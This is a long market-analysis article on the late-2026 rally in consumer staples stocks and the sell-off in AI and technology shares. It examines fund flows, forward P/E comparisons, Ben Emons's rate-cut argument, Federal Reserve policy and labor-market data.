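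Investors who bought tobacco stocks for safety could have done well or badly, depending on the company. Altria was among the leaders of the whole rally, while Philip Morris was November's biggest loser. The two were a single company until 2008. Altria sells mainly in the United States, and Philip Morris does most of its business abroad.

The spread also affects a fund's return, which depends on how much of each stock it holds. XLP holds 34 stocks, with 11% of its money in tobacco and Walmart and Procter & Gamble among its largest positions, according to Mauck. If Philip Morris made up 6% of the fund and Clorox 1% (both weights are invented), Philip Morris's fall would have lowered the fund's return by about 0.7 percentage points. Clorox, the month's most striking winner, rose by much more than Philip Morris fell, but it would have added less than 0.3 points.

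### Did money move out of AI stocks?

Morgan Stanley's figures are returns. 24/7 Wall St. described them as investors "pulling money out of growth and megacap tech" and putting it into defensive stocks, but returns alone cannot show that, because every share sold also has a buyer.

Share prices can change with very little trading. Suppose a company has a million shares, priced at $100 each. After bad news, buyers will pay only $90 a share, and one owner sells 100 shares at that price. The company's market value has fallen by $10 million, although only $9,000 of stock was traded. The $10 million has not gone to Procter & Gamble or anywhere else.

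Fund flows are the money that investors add to a fund minus the money they withdraw. They leave out shares that people and institutions buy directly.

Fund flows ran against price moves in October, the month when staples rose most and the Nasdaq-100 lost almost 7%. Reuters' *Investors pull money from US equity funds ahead of earnings reports* (2026), using data from the fund tracker LSEG Lipper, reports that investors put a net $4.54 billion into US technology funds in the week to 28 October and took $701 million out of health care funds, even though they withdrew $6.65 billion from US equity funds as a whole. Worldwide, technology funds took in $5.5 billion that week, after $5.07 billion the week before, and utilities funds lost $928 million, according to EconoTimes' *Global Equity Funds Extend Six-Week Inflow Run* (2026). AI and chip shares had rebounded for part of that period, which may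 have attracted buyers.

Global technology funds still took in $2.62 billion in the week to 11 November, which included part of the rebound from the post-election plunge. That was about three times as much as health care funds took in, according to Lipper figures in Reuters' *Demand for European funds boosts global equity fund inflows to seven-week high* (2026). Two days later, Bank of America's strategists, led by Michael Hartnett, put the year's flow into technology funds at an annualized $222 billion. They thought many investors felt pessimistic but very few had cut their shareholdings, according to 金融界's *美国银行研报称全球股票基金今年流入1.4万亿美元创纪录* (2026).

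In the week to 25 November, after the S&P 500 had fallen into a correction, investors withdrew $9.27 billion from US technology funds and $30.57 billion from US equity funds in total, the most since September (Faisal, 2026, *Investors Yanked $30.6 Billion From US Stock Funds*). The Nasdaq-100 had already had its worst losses by then, so fund investors, at least, followed the decline and did not start it.

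Nor did investors clearly move into safer sectors. Health care funds lost $2.36 billion that week, although health care is a defensive sector and had shared in the rally. Faisal gives no separate figure for staples funds. Technology, health care and industrial funds together lost $13.89 billion, while all sector funds lost a net $12.41 billion, so the remaining sectors must have taken in a net $1.5 billion or so. 中财网's *AI投资回报疑虑加剧 美股基金录得11周最大净流出* (2026), a Chinese report on the same data, says every sector lost money, which cannot be right if those totals are correct. Staples funds may have received some of the $1.5 billion, but so may funds for banks, energy or utilities.

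The money is more likely to have gone into European shares. European equity funds took in $35.13 billion in the week to 11 November, the most since June 2021. They also attracted money during the withdrawals of late November, and in the week to 2 December they received $11.65 billion, about 68% of the money going into equity funds worldwide, according to 金融界's *全球股票基金单周净申购171.4亿美元 欧洲基金贡献约68%* (2026). Europe's markets hold more old, modestly priced companies and fewer AI stocks, so buying European shares was also a way to diversify away from AI, but it had little to do with American consumer staples.

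Exchange-traded fund (ETF) flows are another measure, but a rather confusing one. US equity ETFs attracted $177.6 billion in November while the main indexes fell, according to Randall. In the latest week of TD Securities' data, $6.3 billion went into QQQ, a large fund that tracks the Nasdaq-100. The bank warned against treating the totals as new money, partly because of tax-loss harvesting. An investor who paid $100 for a technology fund now worth $80 can sell it, use the $20 loss to reduce a tax bill, and buy QQQ with the proceeds. The data then show an outflow from technology funds and an inflow to an index fund, although the investor's opinion of AI hasn't changed.

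ETF investors had not favored defensive sectors earlier in the year either. As of mid-November, they had bought technology and industrial shares in 2026 and moved out of health care and energy, according to *ETF-Investoren kaufen für Milliarden diese Aktien* (Werther, 2026). Investors who wanted safety in November had simpler options than consumer staples, such as ETFs holding ultra-short-term bonds, which are close to cash. Those ETFs took in $9.8 billion during the month, up from $2.8 billion in October.

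Hedge funds were among those selling stocks. Longer-term investors kept putting money in, according to Hedgeweek's *Hedge funds cut equity exposure for fifth week as inflows hit $150bn*. Hedgeweek's *Hedge funds sell US equities for second week as technology positions unwind* links some of the hedge funds' selling to technology. They went back to buying in the week of Thanksgiving, according to Hedgeweek's *Hedge funds return to buying US equities after month-long selloff*. So "money moved" may be a fair description of what some hedge funds did, but not of the market as a whole.

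### A small sector next to a very large one

Technology makes up about 35% of the S&P 500's value and consumer staples about 5%, in round numbers close to the weights at the end of 2025. One percent of the technology sector's value is therefore 0.35% of the index, which equals 7% of the staples sector. With weights of 32% and 6%, it would still equal more than 5%.

If the owners of technology shares moved 1% of their holdings into staples, they would be trying to buy about 7% of every staples company in the index. They would have to offer higher prices to persuade the existing owners, many of whom hold the shares for the dividends, to sell. A shift too small to hurt technology shares much can therefore raise staples shares a good deal. This roughly matches the first three weeks of October, which can be explained without a mass flight from AI.

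The same weights show that the rally was modest in dollars. Between 1 and 20 October, staples' gain of nearly 9% added about 0.45% to the value of the S&P 500, while technology's fall of 3.8% removed about 1.3%. The index still rose slightly, so the other nine sectors must have added at least 0.9%, about twice as much as staples did.

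## Did the safe stocks become more expensive than the AI stocks?

The safe stocks did become more expensive by the usual measure, forward P/E. On 20 October 2026, consumer staples traded at 23.8 times forward earnings and information technology at 19.8, according to FactSet data reported by MarketWatch. This made staples the most expensive sector of the S&P 500. Technology had long held that position because investors usually pay more for profits they expect to grow quickly.

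The two sectors were probably about equally expensive at the start of October. If forecasts did not change over the next 20 days, the price moves imply starting ratios of about 21.8 for staples and 20.6 for technology. Analysts were still raising their technology forecasts, so technology's starting ratio was probably a little higher. A fairly small move in prices was therefore enough to make staples more expensive than technology.

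### How technology became cheaper

Most of the fall in technology's valuation came earlier, while AI stocks were still rising. Keith Lerner, chief investment officer of Truist Wealth, put the sector at 32 times forward earnings in October 2025 and about 17 times in early November 2026, according to the Chinese news service 财联社. The ratio had dropped to 23.0 by June 2026, according to *US MARKET CALL* from the market newsletter Yardeni QuickTakes, and to roughly 21 by the start of October. So about 11 of the 15 points of decline came before the sell-off, because analysts raised their forecasts faster than investors bid up the shares. *Wie nach Dotcom-Blase und Finanzkrise* (2026), an article on the German site finanzen.net, puts the fall at about 42% in a year and compares it to those after the dotcom bubble and the financial crisis.

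On 5 November, the day of the post-election plunge, the technology sector became cheaper than the S&P 500 for the first time since 2017. It closed at 17.1 times forward earnings, compared with 17.9 for the index, according to LSEG figures in EconoTimes' *S&P 500 Information Technology Sector Trades at Valuation Discount* (2026).

Share prices give a rough idea of the two sectors' ratios at the end of November. The staples fund XLP rose about 4% between 20 October and 30 November. If analysts hardly changed their forecasts for staples companies, the sector's ratio was close to 25 by then. On 27 November, the Nasdaq Composite was within 1% of its 5 November close, so technology's ratio was probably still near 17. On these estimates, the gap had grown from 4 points to about 8.

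| Date | Consumer staples | Information technology | S&P 500 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | | 32 | | 财联社, from Truist |
| June 2026 | | 23.0 | 20.4 | Yardeni QuickTakes |
| 20 October 2026 | 23.8 | 19.8 | | MarketWatch, from FactSet |
| 5 November 2026 | | 17.1 | 17.9 | EconoTimes, from LSEG |
| End of November 2026 | about 25 | about 17 | | Estimated from share prices |

Data companies collect forecasts from different analysts, so small differences between rows mean little. The technology sector is also an imperfect stand-in for AI stocks, because it includes Nvidia and Microsoft but not Alphabet, Amazon or Meta.

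### Walmart and Costco

Walmart and Costco account for much of the high figure for staples. In October, Walmart traded at roughly 42 times forward earnings and Costco at 48, although analysts expected their earnings to grow much more slowly than those of technology companies.

Suppose Walmart and Costco make up 30% of the sector's value and trade at an average of 45 times earnings. An investor who puts $100 into the sector at 23.8 times earnings gets a claim on $4.20 of expected profit. The $30 in Walmart and Costco provides $0.67 of that. The other $70 provides $3.53, which is a ratio of 19.8, the same as technology's. If the two retailers make up only 20% of the sector, the rest trades at about 21 times earnings. Either way, the companies that make toothpaste and soap may have been hardly more expensive than chipmakers.

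This fits the opinion of Nationwide strategist Mark Hackett, who told MarketWatch that the rally had left some leading staples stocks, and arguably the whole sector, "less cheap, not universally overvalued". He thought some of the best performers might already be priced for an unusually good future.

### How a price can rise without faster growth

In Emons's definition of a toothpaste rally, valuations rise even though growth does not speed up. A standard formula shows how this can happen. A share is worth the dividends that its owner will receive, but a later dividend counts for less, because the owner has to wait for it and it may never come. The yearly rate at which investors mark down later dividends is the required return, which is also the return they insist on before they will buy. If next year's dividend is D, dividends grow at a rate g forever and the required return is r, then the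 share is worth

D/(1 + r) + D(1 + g)/(1 + r)² + D(1 + g)²/(1 + r)³ + …

Each term equals the previous one multiplied by (1 + g)/(1 + r). As long as r is larger than g, the terms shrink and add up to D/(r − g). The dividend equals next year's earnings multiplied by the payout share, the part of its earnings that a company pays to shareholders. Dividing the price by those earnings gives

price/earnings = payout share / (required return − growth)

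A soap maker that pays out 60% of its earnings and grows 5% a year would trade at 0.6/(0.08 − 0.05) = 20 times earnings if investors required an 8% return. If they came to see soap as unusually safe and accepted 7.5%, the ratio would rise to 0.6/(0.075 − 0.05) = 24. The share price would rise 20% with no change in the company's earnings.

A higher price-to-earnings ratio benefits people who already own the shares but lowers the return for new buyers. At 20 times earnings, a 3% dividend yield plus 5% growth gives a return of 8% a year. At 24 times, the yield falls to 2.5% and the return to 7.5%. If investors later insist on 8% again, the ratio goes back to 20, and someone who bought at 24 loses a sixth of the purchase price.

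The ratio would also rise to 24 if the required return stayed at 8% and investors expected growth of 5.5%, so a higher ratio alone doesn't establish that there was a toothpaste rally. If Hackett is right that demand had not suddenly improved, a lower required return was probably the main cause of the increase in October.

The formula also shows why expensive shares are more sensitive to changes in the required return. With the same payout share, a price of 48 times earnings, like Costco's, implies a gap of only 1.25 percentage points between the required return and growth. If the required return rises by half a percentage point, the price falls 29%, to about 34 times earnings. The soap maker's shares, at 24 times earnings, would fall only 17%. The formula is less useful for chipmakers, because it assumes steady growth and their earnings can double or halve within a few years.

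### How much depends on the forecasts

Technology's low ratio depends on analysts' forecasts. Suppose a technology share costs $198 and analysts expect earnings of $10, which gives the October ratio of 19.8. If the company earns $8.32 instead, a buyer at $198 has paid 23.8 times earnings, as much as for staples. Technology was cheaper in October only if its earnings then fell short of forecasts by less than about 17%, assuming that staples companies met their own forecasts.

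Analysts had raised their earnings forecasts for technology by about 17% in three months, according to a 30 October note by Lerner and his colleague Jake Reid, quoted by EconoTimes. Without those increases, technology's October ratio would have been about 23.2, so they accounted for nearly all of the difference between the two sectors. Lerner and Reid wrote that "the key risk is earnings estimates."

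The later fall in prices gave buyers of technology stocks more protection against weak earnings. At the price-to-earnings ratios estimated for the end of November, technology earnings could be about 30% below forecasts before the sector became as expensive as staples.

### The case that technology was cheap

In *Tech Is Top Dog Again As Investors Conclude It Is Cheap* (21 September 2026), the market strategist Ed Yardeni argued that the low ratios were good news. He pointed out that analysts were raising earnings forecasts faster than share prices were rising, which had made the technology and communication services sectors cheaper, along with chipmakers and the "Magnificent Seven" (Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Tesla). He expected investors to gain confidence in what he calls "fabulous earnings momentum" (FEMO).

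The name is a play on FOMO, the fear of missing out, which his newsletter blames for the bubble of the late 1990s. In that bubble, investors paid more and more for each dollar of expected profit. In 2026, the expected profits themselves were growing, and the newsletter argued that price gains driven by earnings should last longer than gains driven by higher multiples.

Some of the growth had already happened. Nvidia's data center revenue reached $89 billion in the quarter that ended in July, up 117% from a year earlier, and Dell's revenue from AI servers doubled to $16.4 billion. Profit forecasts also rose faster than share prices across the S&P 500. Forecasts rose 31% between the start of the year and 21 October, while the index rose 13.3%, so its forward P/E fell 13.5%, according to calculations by Yardeni's firm reported in EconoTimes' *S&P 500 Profit Forecasts Climb 31% as Valuation Multiple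 Falls* (2026).

Two weeks later the gain in forecasts was 34% and the gain in prices only 7%. The index's ratio of 17.7 on 5 November was the lowest in three years and below its ten-year average of 19.1, according to market commentator Charlie Bilello's figures in 24/7 Wall St.'s *S&P 500 Forward P/E Falls to 17.7* (2026). The ratio fell until October because forecasts were rising, and after that mainly because investors were selling. Yardeni (2026), in *US SECTORS CALL*, likewise attributed November's losses more to falling multiples than to analysts' forecasts, which "remain bullish".

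Lerner thought the sell-off had strengthened the argument. He wrote that investors had already counted on a lot of good news when technology stocks traded at 32 times earnings. At about half that multiple, they expected so much bad news that even a little good news could have a large effect. He also thought slower data-center construction might help the biggest buyers of AI equipment by conserving their cash and prolonging the boom.

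By 22 November Yardeni was more cautious about technology than his September argument might suggest. He advised holding the sector only in proportion to its share of the S&P 500, even though he thought it was cheap and it had lost 15.2% since 3 August. For staples, which had gained 8.6%, he recommended a holding smaller than their share of the index.

### The case that the forecasts were too high

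Yardeni's September argument came with a condition, which was that analysts' "exuberant earnings expectations are rational". There were several reasons to doubt it.

Technology stocks looked much cheaper against forecast earnings than against what companies had actually earned. In *Forward P/E chart frames tech as cheap by using raised earnings estimates*, Alex Mark (2026), who writes for a small financial blog, examined a chart circulating on social media that showed technology at 18.4 times forward earnings, below its ten-year average of 23.0. Mark accepted the chart's numbers but added that in September technology had cost about 38 times its earnings over the past year, and about 73 times its average inflation-adjusted earnings over the past ten years.

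Profits would have to rise by roughly 90% for a price-to-earnings ratio of 38 on past earnings to become about 20 on expected earnings. That figure overstates the growth analysts expected, because reported earnings usually include costs that forecasts leave out. Even so, analysts expected profits to grow very fast from an already high level.

Analysts also tend to be too optimistic. Over the past 25 years, their forecasts at the start of a year exceeded the S&P 500's eventual earnings by 5.9% on average, according to FactSet figures in MarketWatch's *Analysts see record S&P 500 earnings next year* (2026). The forecasts were too high in 16 of those years, so the average overestimate in those years must have been at least 9%. For 2027 analysts expected earnings of $427.70 a share, about 17% more than the $367.07 for 2026. If that forecast were too high by the average 5.9%, earnings would be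 about $404, only 10% more than in 2026.

Errors of this size would not have closed the gap between the sectors. A 9% shortfall would have raised technology's October ratio to 21.8, still below that of staples. But these errors are for the whole index, where strong results in one industry can offset weak results in another. Forecasts for a single fast-growing sector can be further off.

By November companies were also beating analysts' estimates by the narrowest margin in about four years. Third-quarter earnings were coming in only 2.7% above estimates, compared with an average of 7.5% over the past five years, according to MarketWatch's *Corporate America's profit numbers are just barely beating Wall Street's expectations* (2026). Earlier in the boom, shares had been cheaper than they looked because earnings often beat the forecasts used in the ratio, but this discount had since shrunk.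 Expectations for the fourth quarter were no easier to meet. EconoTimes' *FactSet Sees S&P 500's Other 493 Outpacing Magnificent Seven in Q4 Earnings* (2026) reported that in October analysts were forecasting earnings growth of 23.6% for the Magnificent Seven and 30.6% for the other 493 companies in the index.

A low forward P/E is a particularly poor guide for companies with boom-and-slump profits, such as memory-chip makers. If a company earns $10 a share in a boom, its shares might cost $100 at the top, which looks very cheap at 10 times earnings. If earnings then fall to $2 in a slump, the shares might drop to $60, which looks expensive at 30 times earnings. An investor who bought at 10 times earnings would have lost 40%. If the AI boom was near its top in late 2026, technology's ratio of 17 could be misleading in the same way.

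Accounting rules also raise reported profits while companies are building quickly. When a cloud company buys $10 billion of chips that will last five years, the chipmaker records $10 billion of revenue at once, while the cloud company records a cost of $2 billion a year. Many of the sellers are in the technology sector, but three of the largest buyers, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta, are outside it. The sector's forecasts therefore include much of the boom's revenue but leave out much of its cost. If the buyers order less, the chipmakers' profits fall immediately.

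Doubt about whether the buyers would earn their money back drove much of the selling. The neocloud CoreWeave had a revenue backlog of about $104 billion at midyear, around ten years of sales at its current pace, but it lost $626 million in the second quarter and paid $640 million in net interest. Mark also points out that AI spending was going to leave four large technology companies with less cash in 2026 and 2027, although they were expected to generate much more by 2030.

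Michael Martin, founder of the website TraderMindset.com, was skeptical because of price trends rather than forecasts. He said in early November that he was not buying because everything was in a downtrend, and that a lower price did not make a share a better investment. Martin gave a reason to wait, but he did not answer Lerner's argument, because a lower price does make a share a better investment if the forecasts are right.

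Ordinary optimism among analysts would probably not have made technology stocks as expensive as staples. A sharp drop in data center orders could have, and at October prices the drop would not have needed to be extreme.

### Which gap was the widest since 1998?

Emons's first piece of evidence for a toothpaste rally is the gap between the forward P/Es of staples and technology, which he found to be the widest since 1998. Lichtenberg reports this finding without giving the two ratios or saying which sector is more expensive. Earlier in the same article, Lichtenberg writes that investors last paid "this much more for tech than for toothpaste" when Fortune was publishing Warren Buffett's warnings in 1999. This implies that technology is more expensive, but FactSet's figures show that staples are.

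Emons almost certainly meant that staples were more expensive. He published his note on 29 November, more than three weeks after technology had become cheaper than the S&P 500 as a whole. A premium for technology also could not have been the widest since 1998. In early 2000, technology's forward P/E reached 55.0 while the index's was 25.0, and no technology premium in 2026 came close to that.

Lichtenberg's sentence about 1999 is therefore wrong if it refers to forward P/Es. Investors had paid far more for technology only a year earlier, when its forward P/E was 32, and by November 2026 the premium had disappeared. The sentence may be more accurate if it refers to past earnings, since technology still traded at 38 times past earnings in September.

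It is unclear whether Emons subtracted one ratio from the other or divided them, and the choice can change which year had the widest gap. For example, a staples ratio of 24 and a technology ratio of 20 are 4 points apart, as are ratios of 12 and 8, but staples are 20% more expensive in the first case and 50% more expensive in the second. It is also unclear whether the gap was wider in 1998 or his data begin then.

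If staples really were this much more expensive than technology in 1998, that precedent does not fit well with Fortune's headline, which calls the trade a playbook for the bursting of the dotcom bubble. The bubble did not burst until 2000, and technology shares made some of their largest gains between 1998 and then.

### Why Topdown Charts called defensive stocks cheap

In mid-November, Callum Thomas (2026), in *[Chart]*, head of research at Topdown Charts, compared the valuations of technology and defensive stocks with that of the whole index. Thomas found technology "stretched" and defensive stocks "extreme cheap". These findings and FactSet's figures can both be right, because they cover different companies and use different measures.

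Thomas's group includes health care and utilities as well as staples, so it can look cheap even when one of its three sectors is the most expensive in the market. For example, if staples cost 24 times earnings, health care 14 and utilities 13 (the last two numbers are invented), the simple average is 17, a little below the S&P 500's ratio in November.

Thomas also compares the group with the index instead of with technology, and his measure is probably not the current forward P/E. Technology's forward P/E was slightly lower than the index's on 5 November, which hardly fits his description of technology as stretched. A measure based on past earnings would fit much better, because it leaves out the forecast rise in technology profits and so makes technology look expensive and defensive stocks look cheap beside it. Investors who trust the forecasts will prefer FactSet's comparison to Thomas's,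 which is more useful to those who don't.

Thomas writes that when defensive stocks are cheap compared with the index, "it means no one wants them." That interpretation fits staples less well, because they had just gained 11% in a month.

### Coca-Cola in 1998

Even a company that keeps growing can be a bad investment at too high a price. Coca-Cola's shares reached almost $89 in July 1998, about 54 times the $1.64 a share that the company had earned in 1997. People went on drinking Coca-Cola, and by 2007 earnings had grown 57%, to $2.57 a share. But in July 2008 the shares cost only about $50, because investors were now paying less than 20 times earnings. Dividends over the ten years came to roughly $9.50 a share, so someone who bought at the peak had still lost about a third of the money. (These prices are from before the company split its shares in 2012.)

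The example starts from the worst possible month, and the staples sector in 2026 was far less expensive. If its ratio fell from 23.8 to 20 over ten years, that would take about 1.7 percentage points a year off an investor's return, which steady growth and dividends could easily make up. Costco is closer to the example. If its ratio fell from 48 to 24 over ten years, its earnings would have to double to keep the share price where it was.

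## Was the move a response to rising interest rates or to fear of a recession?

Higher interest rates probably helped push AI stocks down, but they do not explain why staples rose, because higher rates usually hurt staples too. Fear of a recession would explain the rise in staples, but in October bond yields were rising and energy was the best-performing sector, which is unusual when investors expect a recession. Ben Emons links the two explanations by arguing that more expensive borrowing slows growth later and eventually leads the Fed to cut rates.

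### Emons's argument

Emons starts from a speech that Federal Reserve chair Kevin Warsh gave on 28 August at an annual conference in Jackson Hole, Wyoming. Lichtenberg reports that, by Emons's measure, financial markets had tightened by about 137 basis points between the speech and Emons's note of 29 November. Economic data justified only about 42 of these, leaving an excess of 95. Emons concluded that "markets have already done much of the central bank's tightening." Using standard estimates, he expects this to take 0.5 to 0.9 percentage points off real growth (growth after inflation) over the next four quarters, mostly in 2027.

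He measures a tightening in financial conditions, meaning how easily and cheaply households and companies can raise money. The Fed directly controls only a very short-term interest rate, so economists build indexes that also include government bond yields, the extra interest companies pay above those yields, share prices and the value of the dollar. They often convert the result into an equivalent change in the Fed's rate.

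Suppose an index, using invented weights, counts each percentage point on the ten-year government yield, or on the extra interest companies pay, as one point of tightening, and each 10% fall in share prices as half a point. If the yield rises by 0.5 points, companies' extra interest rises by 0.3 and shares fall 7%, conditions have tightened by 0.5 + 0.3 + 0.35 = 1.15 points, or 115 basis points. Falling share prices account for about 30% of that. Lichtenberg does not say how Emons built his measure, but if it includes share prices, as most such indexes do, then part of the 137 basis points is the AI sell-off itself and cannot have caused it.

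Tighter financial conditions slow the economy through many separate decisions. The monthly payment on a 30-year, $400,000 mortgage is about $2,530 at 6.5% interest and $2,800 at 7.5%, so some families don't buy a house or the furniture for it. Companies drop projects that no longer cover the cost of a loan, and people whose shares have fallen spend less. These effects take time because most borrowers keep their old interest rate until a loan comes due, and builders finish what they have started, so Emons expects most of the effect in 2027.

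A drag on growth of 0.5 to 0.9 percentage points would not normally cause a recession by itself, since an economy that would otherwise have grown 2% would still grow 1.1% to 1.5%. Emons does not estimate the odds of a recession, and his figures alone would not support a high estimate.

His argument also depends on what investors expect the Fed to do, because bond yields rise partly in anticipation of rate increases. If the Fed decided that higher yields had already tightened financial conditions enough and left rates alone, some of those yields would fall again and undo part of the tightening.

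### Betting on a rate cut

Emons's trade is a bet that the Fed will switch to cutting rates, and that short-term rates will then fall faster than long-term ones. This is reasonable to expect from a cut, because the yield on a two-year government note mostly reflects what investors expect the Fed to do over the next two years. The ten-year yield also depends on rates long after that, on inflation and on how many bonds governments and companies are selling.

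A bond's price rises when its yield falls. One way to make Emons's bet is to buy two-year notes and sell borrowed ten-year notes. A one-percentage-point change in yield moves the price of a two-year note by roughly 2% and that of a ten-year note by roughly 8%, so an investor might buy $40 million of two-year notes and sell $10 million of ten-year notes. Each position then gains or loses about $8,000 per basis point, and if both yields change by the same amount, the gain on one offsets the loss on the other. The table shows four invented outcomes.

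| What happens | Two-year yield | Ten-year yield | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Fed cuts rates | −100 basis points | −40 basis points | Gain of $480,000 |
| Both yields fall equally | −100 basis points | −100 basis points | Nothing |
| The Fed keeps raising rates | +50 basis points | +10 basis points | Loss of $320,000 |
| Heavy borrowing raises long-term yields | No change | +50 basis points | Gain of $400,000 |

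In the last case, the trade makes money without a rate cut or any slowdown, so a profit would not prove that Emons was right about the economy.

The trade would have started badly on the day of the Jackson Hole speech. *After Watching Warsh* (Sosnick, 2026) reports that two-year yields rose 7 basis points that day while long-term yields barely moved.

### The Fed before its December meeting

The Fed was still raising rates when Emons wrote. Warsh had said at Jackson Hole that financial conditions did not look restrictive enough, so he wanted at least some of the tightening that followed (Real Investment Advice, *Warsh Makes A Hawkish Pivot*, 2026). On 16 September the Fed raised its rate for the first time since July 2023 (Thackray, *Don't fight the Fed*, 2026). It held rates on 28 October, although two officials, Lisa Cook and Beth Hammack, pushed for another quarter-point increase (Central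 Banking, *Fed holds rates as Warsh cuts number of meetings*, 2026).

All 93 economists in a Reuters poll expected a quarter-point increase, to a range of 4% to 4.25%, at the Fed's next meeting on 9 December, and 52 expected at least one more after that, according to International Business Times' *A Fed Rate Hike Is Widely Expected Next Week* (2026). A month earlier, a similar share had expected December's increase to be the last. Forecasters were moving away from Emons's view, though he was predicting an eventual reversal and they were mostly looking a few months ahead.

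Inflation was the reason. Consumer prices rose 0.4% in October, after rising 0.6% in September, and core prices, excluding food and energy, rose 0.3%. Both October figures were 0.1 percentage points above forecasts (Rugaber, 2026, *Inflation runs hotter than expected*). The government published no annual rate because a shutdown had interrupted its data collection in October 2025. Riccardo Trezzi, a former Fed economist, estimated annual inflation at 4%, up from 3.7% in September, and core inflation at 2.8%, up from 2.6%. The Fed's target is 2%.

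Energy explains much of the difference. Gasoline cost 37% more in October than a year earlier, after months of conflict with Iran. Its price then fell as investors hoped the conflict was fading. A gallon averaged $3.98 on 10 November, down from $4.37 a month before, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Inflation Rises 0.4% in October as Average Gas Drops Below $4* (2026). If oil stayed cheaper, inflation would slow and the Fed would find it easier to cut rates, as Emons expects. But core inflation was also rising, and air fares and delivery charges had begun to reflect the earlier increase in fuel costs.

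AI was adding to inflation as well. Rugaber reports that data-center construction had raised the prices of chips, electricity and consumer electronics, and that computers cost nearly 10% more in September than a year earlier. A slump in AI spending would therefore slow both growth and inflation, so the Fed could cut rates in response. The Fed doesn't have that freedom in an ordinary oil shock, because growth slows while prices keep rising.

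The accounting and consulting firm RSM disagreed with Emons about how tight conditions were. On 3 December, RSM's *Market Minute* (2026) put the ten-year government yield at around 5% and nominal growth, which includes inflation, at 6% in the third quarter. RSM found it hard to call conditions tight on those figures. If a company's sales grow as fast as the economy, its income grows at a higher rate than the 5% interest it pays on a loan. RSM's models implied the Fed should raise its rate by at least another full point based on overall inflation, or by half a point based on core inflation.

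Emons measures how much conditions changed, while RSM compares the level of rates with growth. Both can be right if borrowing was very easy in August. In that case, though, a large tightening might only bring conditions back to normal, and Emons's estimate of the damage would be too high. RSM's comparison is also weak, because few borrowers pay as little as the government, and a young AI company with no profits pays far more than 5%.

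### Was the economy weakening?

Growth was fast in the third quarter. The government first estimated that the economy grew at an annual rate of 3.4%, mostly because of consumer spending, as Rugaber reports. It later raised the estimate to 4.3%.

Hiring looked much weaker. Employers cut 6,000 jobs in November, when analysts had expected a gain of about 90,000 (Rainey, 2026, *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*). The government also lowered its estimates of job growth from 60,000 to 3,000 for September and from 165,000 to 144,000 for October (Money Tracker Daily, 2026, *Jobs Report*). Job growth averaged 47,000 a month from September through November.

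Unemployment nevertheless fell to 4.0%, because the labor force shrank by about 178,000 people in November. It had shrunk by a million over the year. Heather Long, chief economist at Navy Federal Credit Union, called the jobs report "shockingly weak", while Carl Weinberg of High Frequency Economics called it "awesomely strong", saying that nearly everyone who wanted a job already had one.

The wage figures support Long's view. Hourly wages grew 3% over the year, which Long describes as the slowest growth in more than five years. Pay should have been rising quickly if employers had been competing for scarce workers. Prices rose 3.7%, so the average worker's hourly pay bought about 0.7% less than a year earlier.

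People also seemed to be spending less on things they could do without. Hotels, restaurants and other leisure businesses lost 31,000 jobs in November. Chris Butler, who runs an importer of artificial Christmas trees, told Rugaber that most customers were spending $200 or less on a tree, compared with the $300 to $400 that many had paid during the pandemic. The pandemic was an unusually good time for such purchases, so his comparison is little evidence of how spending changed in the autumn of 2026.

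CBS News' *U.S. labor market unexpectedly shed 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) linked the slowdown in hiring to high interest rates and inflation. This would fit Emons's argument, though a full effect after three months would be quicker than he predicted. But government employers cut 12,000 jobs, while private companies added 6,000. Most economists found the report confusing and still expected the Fed to raise rates, according to Global News' *U.S. saw surprise November job losses as economists still expect rate hike* (2026).

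The report also came too late to explain the toothpaste rally, because staples had made most of their gains by the end of October, five weeks earlier. Cameron (2026) writes in *Inflation report finds prices rose faster than expected before midterms* that the first figures for October, published in early November, showed 165,000 new jobs when forecasters had expected only 65,000. MarketWatch described the labor market and consumer spending as cooling by 20 October, so some investors may already have feared a recession, though they had much less evidence than they would have in December.

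The AI sell-off could cause a recession. AI construction was supporting growth and even factory employment, so a sharp cut in that spending would hurt companies and workers with little connection to the stock market. Chittum reports that after Nvidia reinstated Jensen Huang, some of his supporters described the November sell-off as a warning of wider economic danger. Many of them had money or careers in technology, but AI spending does affect the wider economy. An investor who feared such a recession would sell AI stocks first and buy staples as protection.

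### Staples in the last four recessions

Staples have usually held up well when the economy shrinks. In the last four recessions, the sector gained an average of 2.2% in the first six months and nearly 6% in the first year, according to Dow Jones Market Data figures that MarketWatch reported. These gains are modest, but the overall stock market often falls in a recession.

Four recessions are a very small sample. Returns of 12%, 9%, 3% and −15% (all invented) average a little over 2%, but an investor who bought at the start of the fourth recession would have lost 15%.

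Dow Jones's average also depends on which periods it counts as recessions. It uses any two consecutive quarters of falling real output. The official US dates come from the National Bureau of Economic Research, a private organization whose committee looks for a significant decline across the economy, using employment, income, spending and production. The committee counts 2001 as a recession, although current data don't show two consecutive quarters of falling output that year, and leaves out 2022, when the figures published at the time did. Dow Jones's average may therefore omit the recession that followed the dotcom boom, which investors in 2026 most wanted to know about.

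Even when both methods identify a recession, they can give it different start dates. The official recession of 2007–2009 began in December 2007, but output did not start falling quarter after quarter until the second half of 2008. The recession's first six months therefore cover quite different periods for share prices depending on the method, and only the later period includes the collapse of the bank Lehman Brothers.

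Investors also can't use the averages to predict how staples will perform after a large rally. XLP's gain of about 13% in October and November was more than twice the average for the first year of a recession. If investors were preparing for a recession, the price of staples stocks already reflected much of the protection they expected before one began.

### Why did staples rise while bonds fell?

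Staples often do badly when bond yields rise. Many people own them for a steady dividend, and higher yields make the safer income from government bonds more attractive. Yet staples had their best month of the rally during a sharp bond sell-off.

MarketWatch attributed the move to heavy borrowing, which had made government bonds, known as Treasuries, less attractive. Technology companies were selling large amounts of debt to pay for AI, and governments were selling more to cover their deficits. The extra supply pushed bond prices down, and investors who wanted safety bought shares in soap companies instead.

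Staples shares can gain value while bond yields rise, even though higher yields are bad for them. The required return on a share is roughly the government bond yield plus an extra return for risk. If the yield rises from 4.5% to 5% while the extra return falls from 3.5% to 2.5%, the required return drops from 8% to 7.5%, and the share becomes more valuable. For the extra return to fall that much, investors would have to see staples as much safer than before.

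Some evidence supports the borrowing part of the explanation. J.P. Morgan (2026) estimated that five large cloud companies and Nvidia had issued about $320 billion of debt so far in 2026, and thought this might be causing a supply and demand problem in long-term bonds. But the US government's deficit was about $1.8 trillion in fiscal 2025, more than five times as much. J.P. Morgan also listed fast growth and worsening government finances among the obstacles to keeping yields down. AI companies were probably adding to the pressure on bonds without being its main source.

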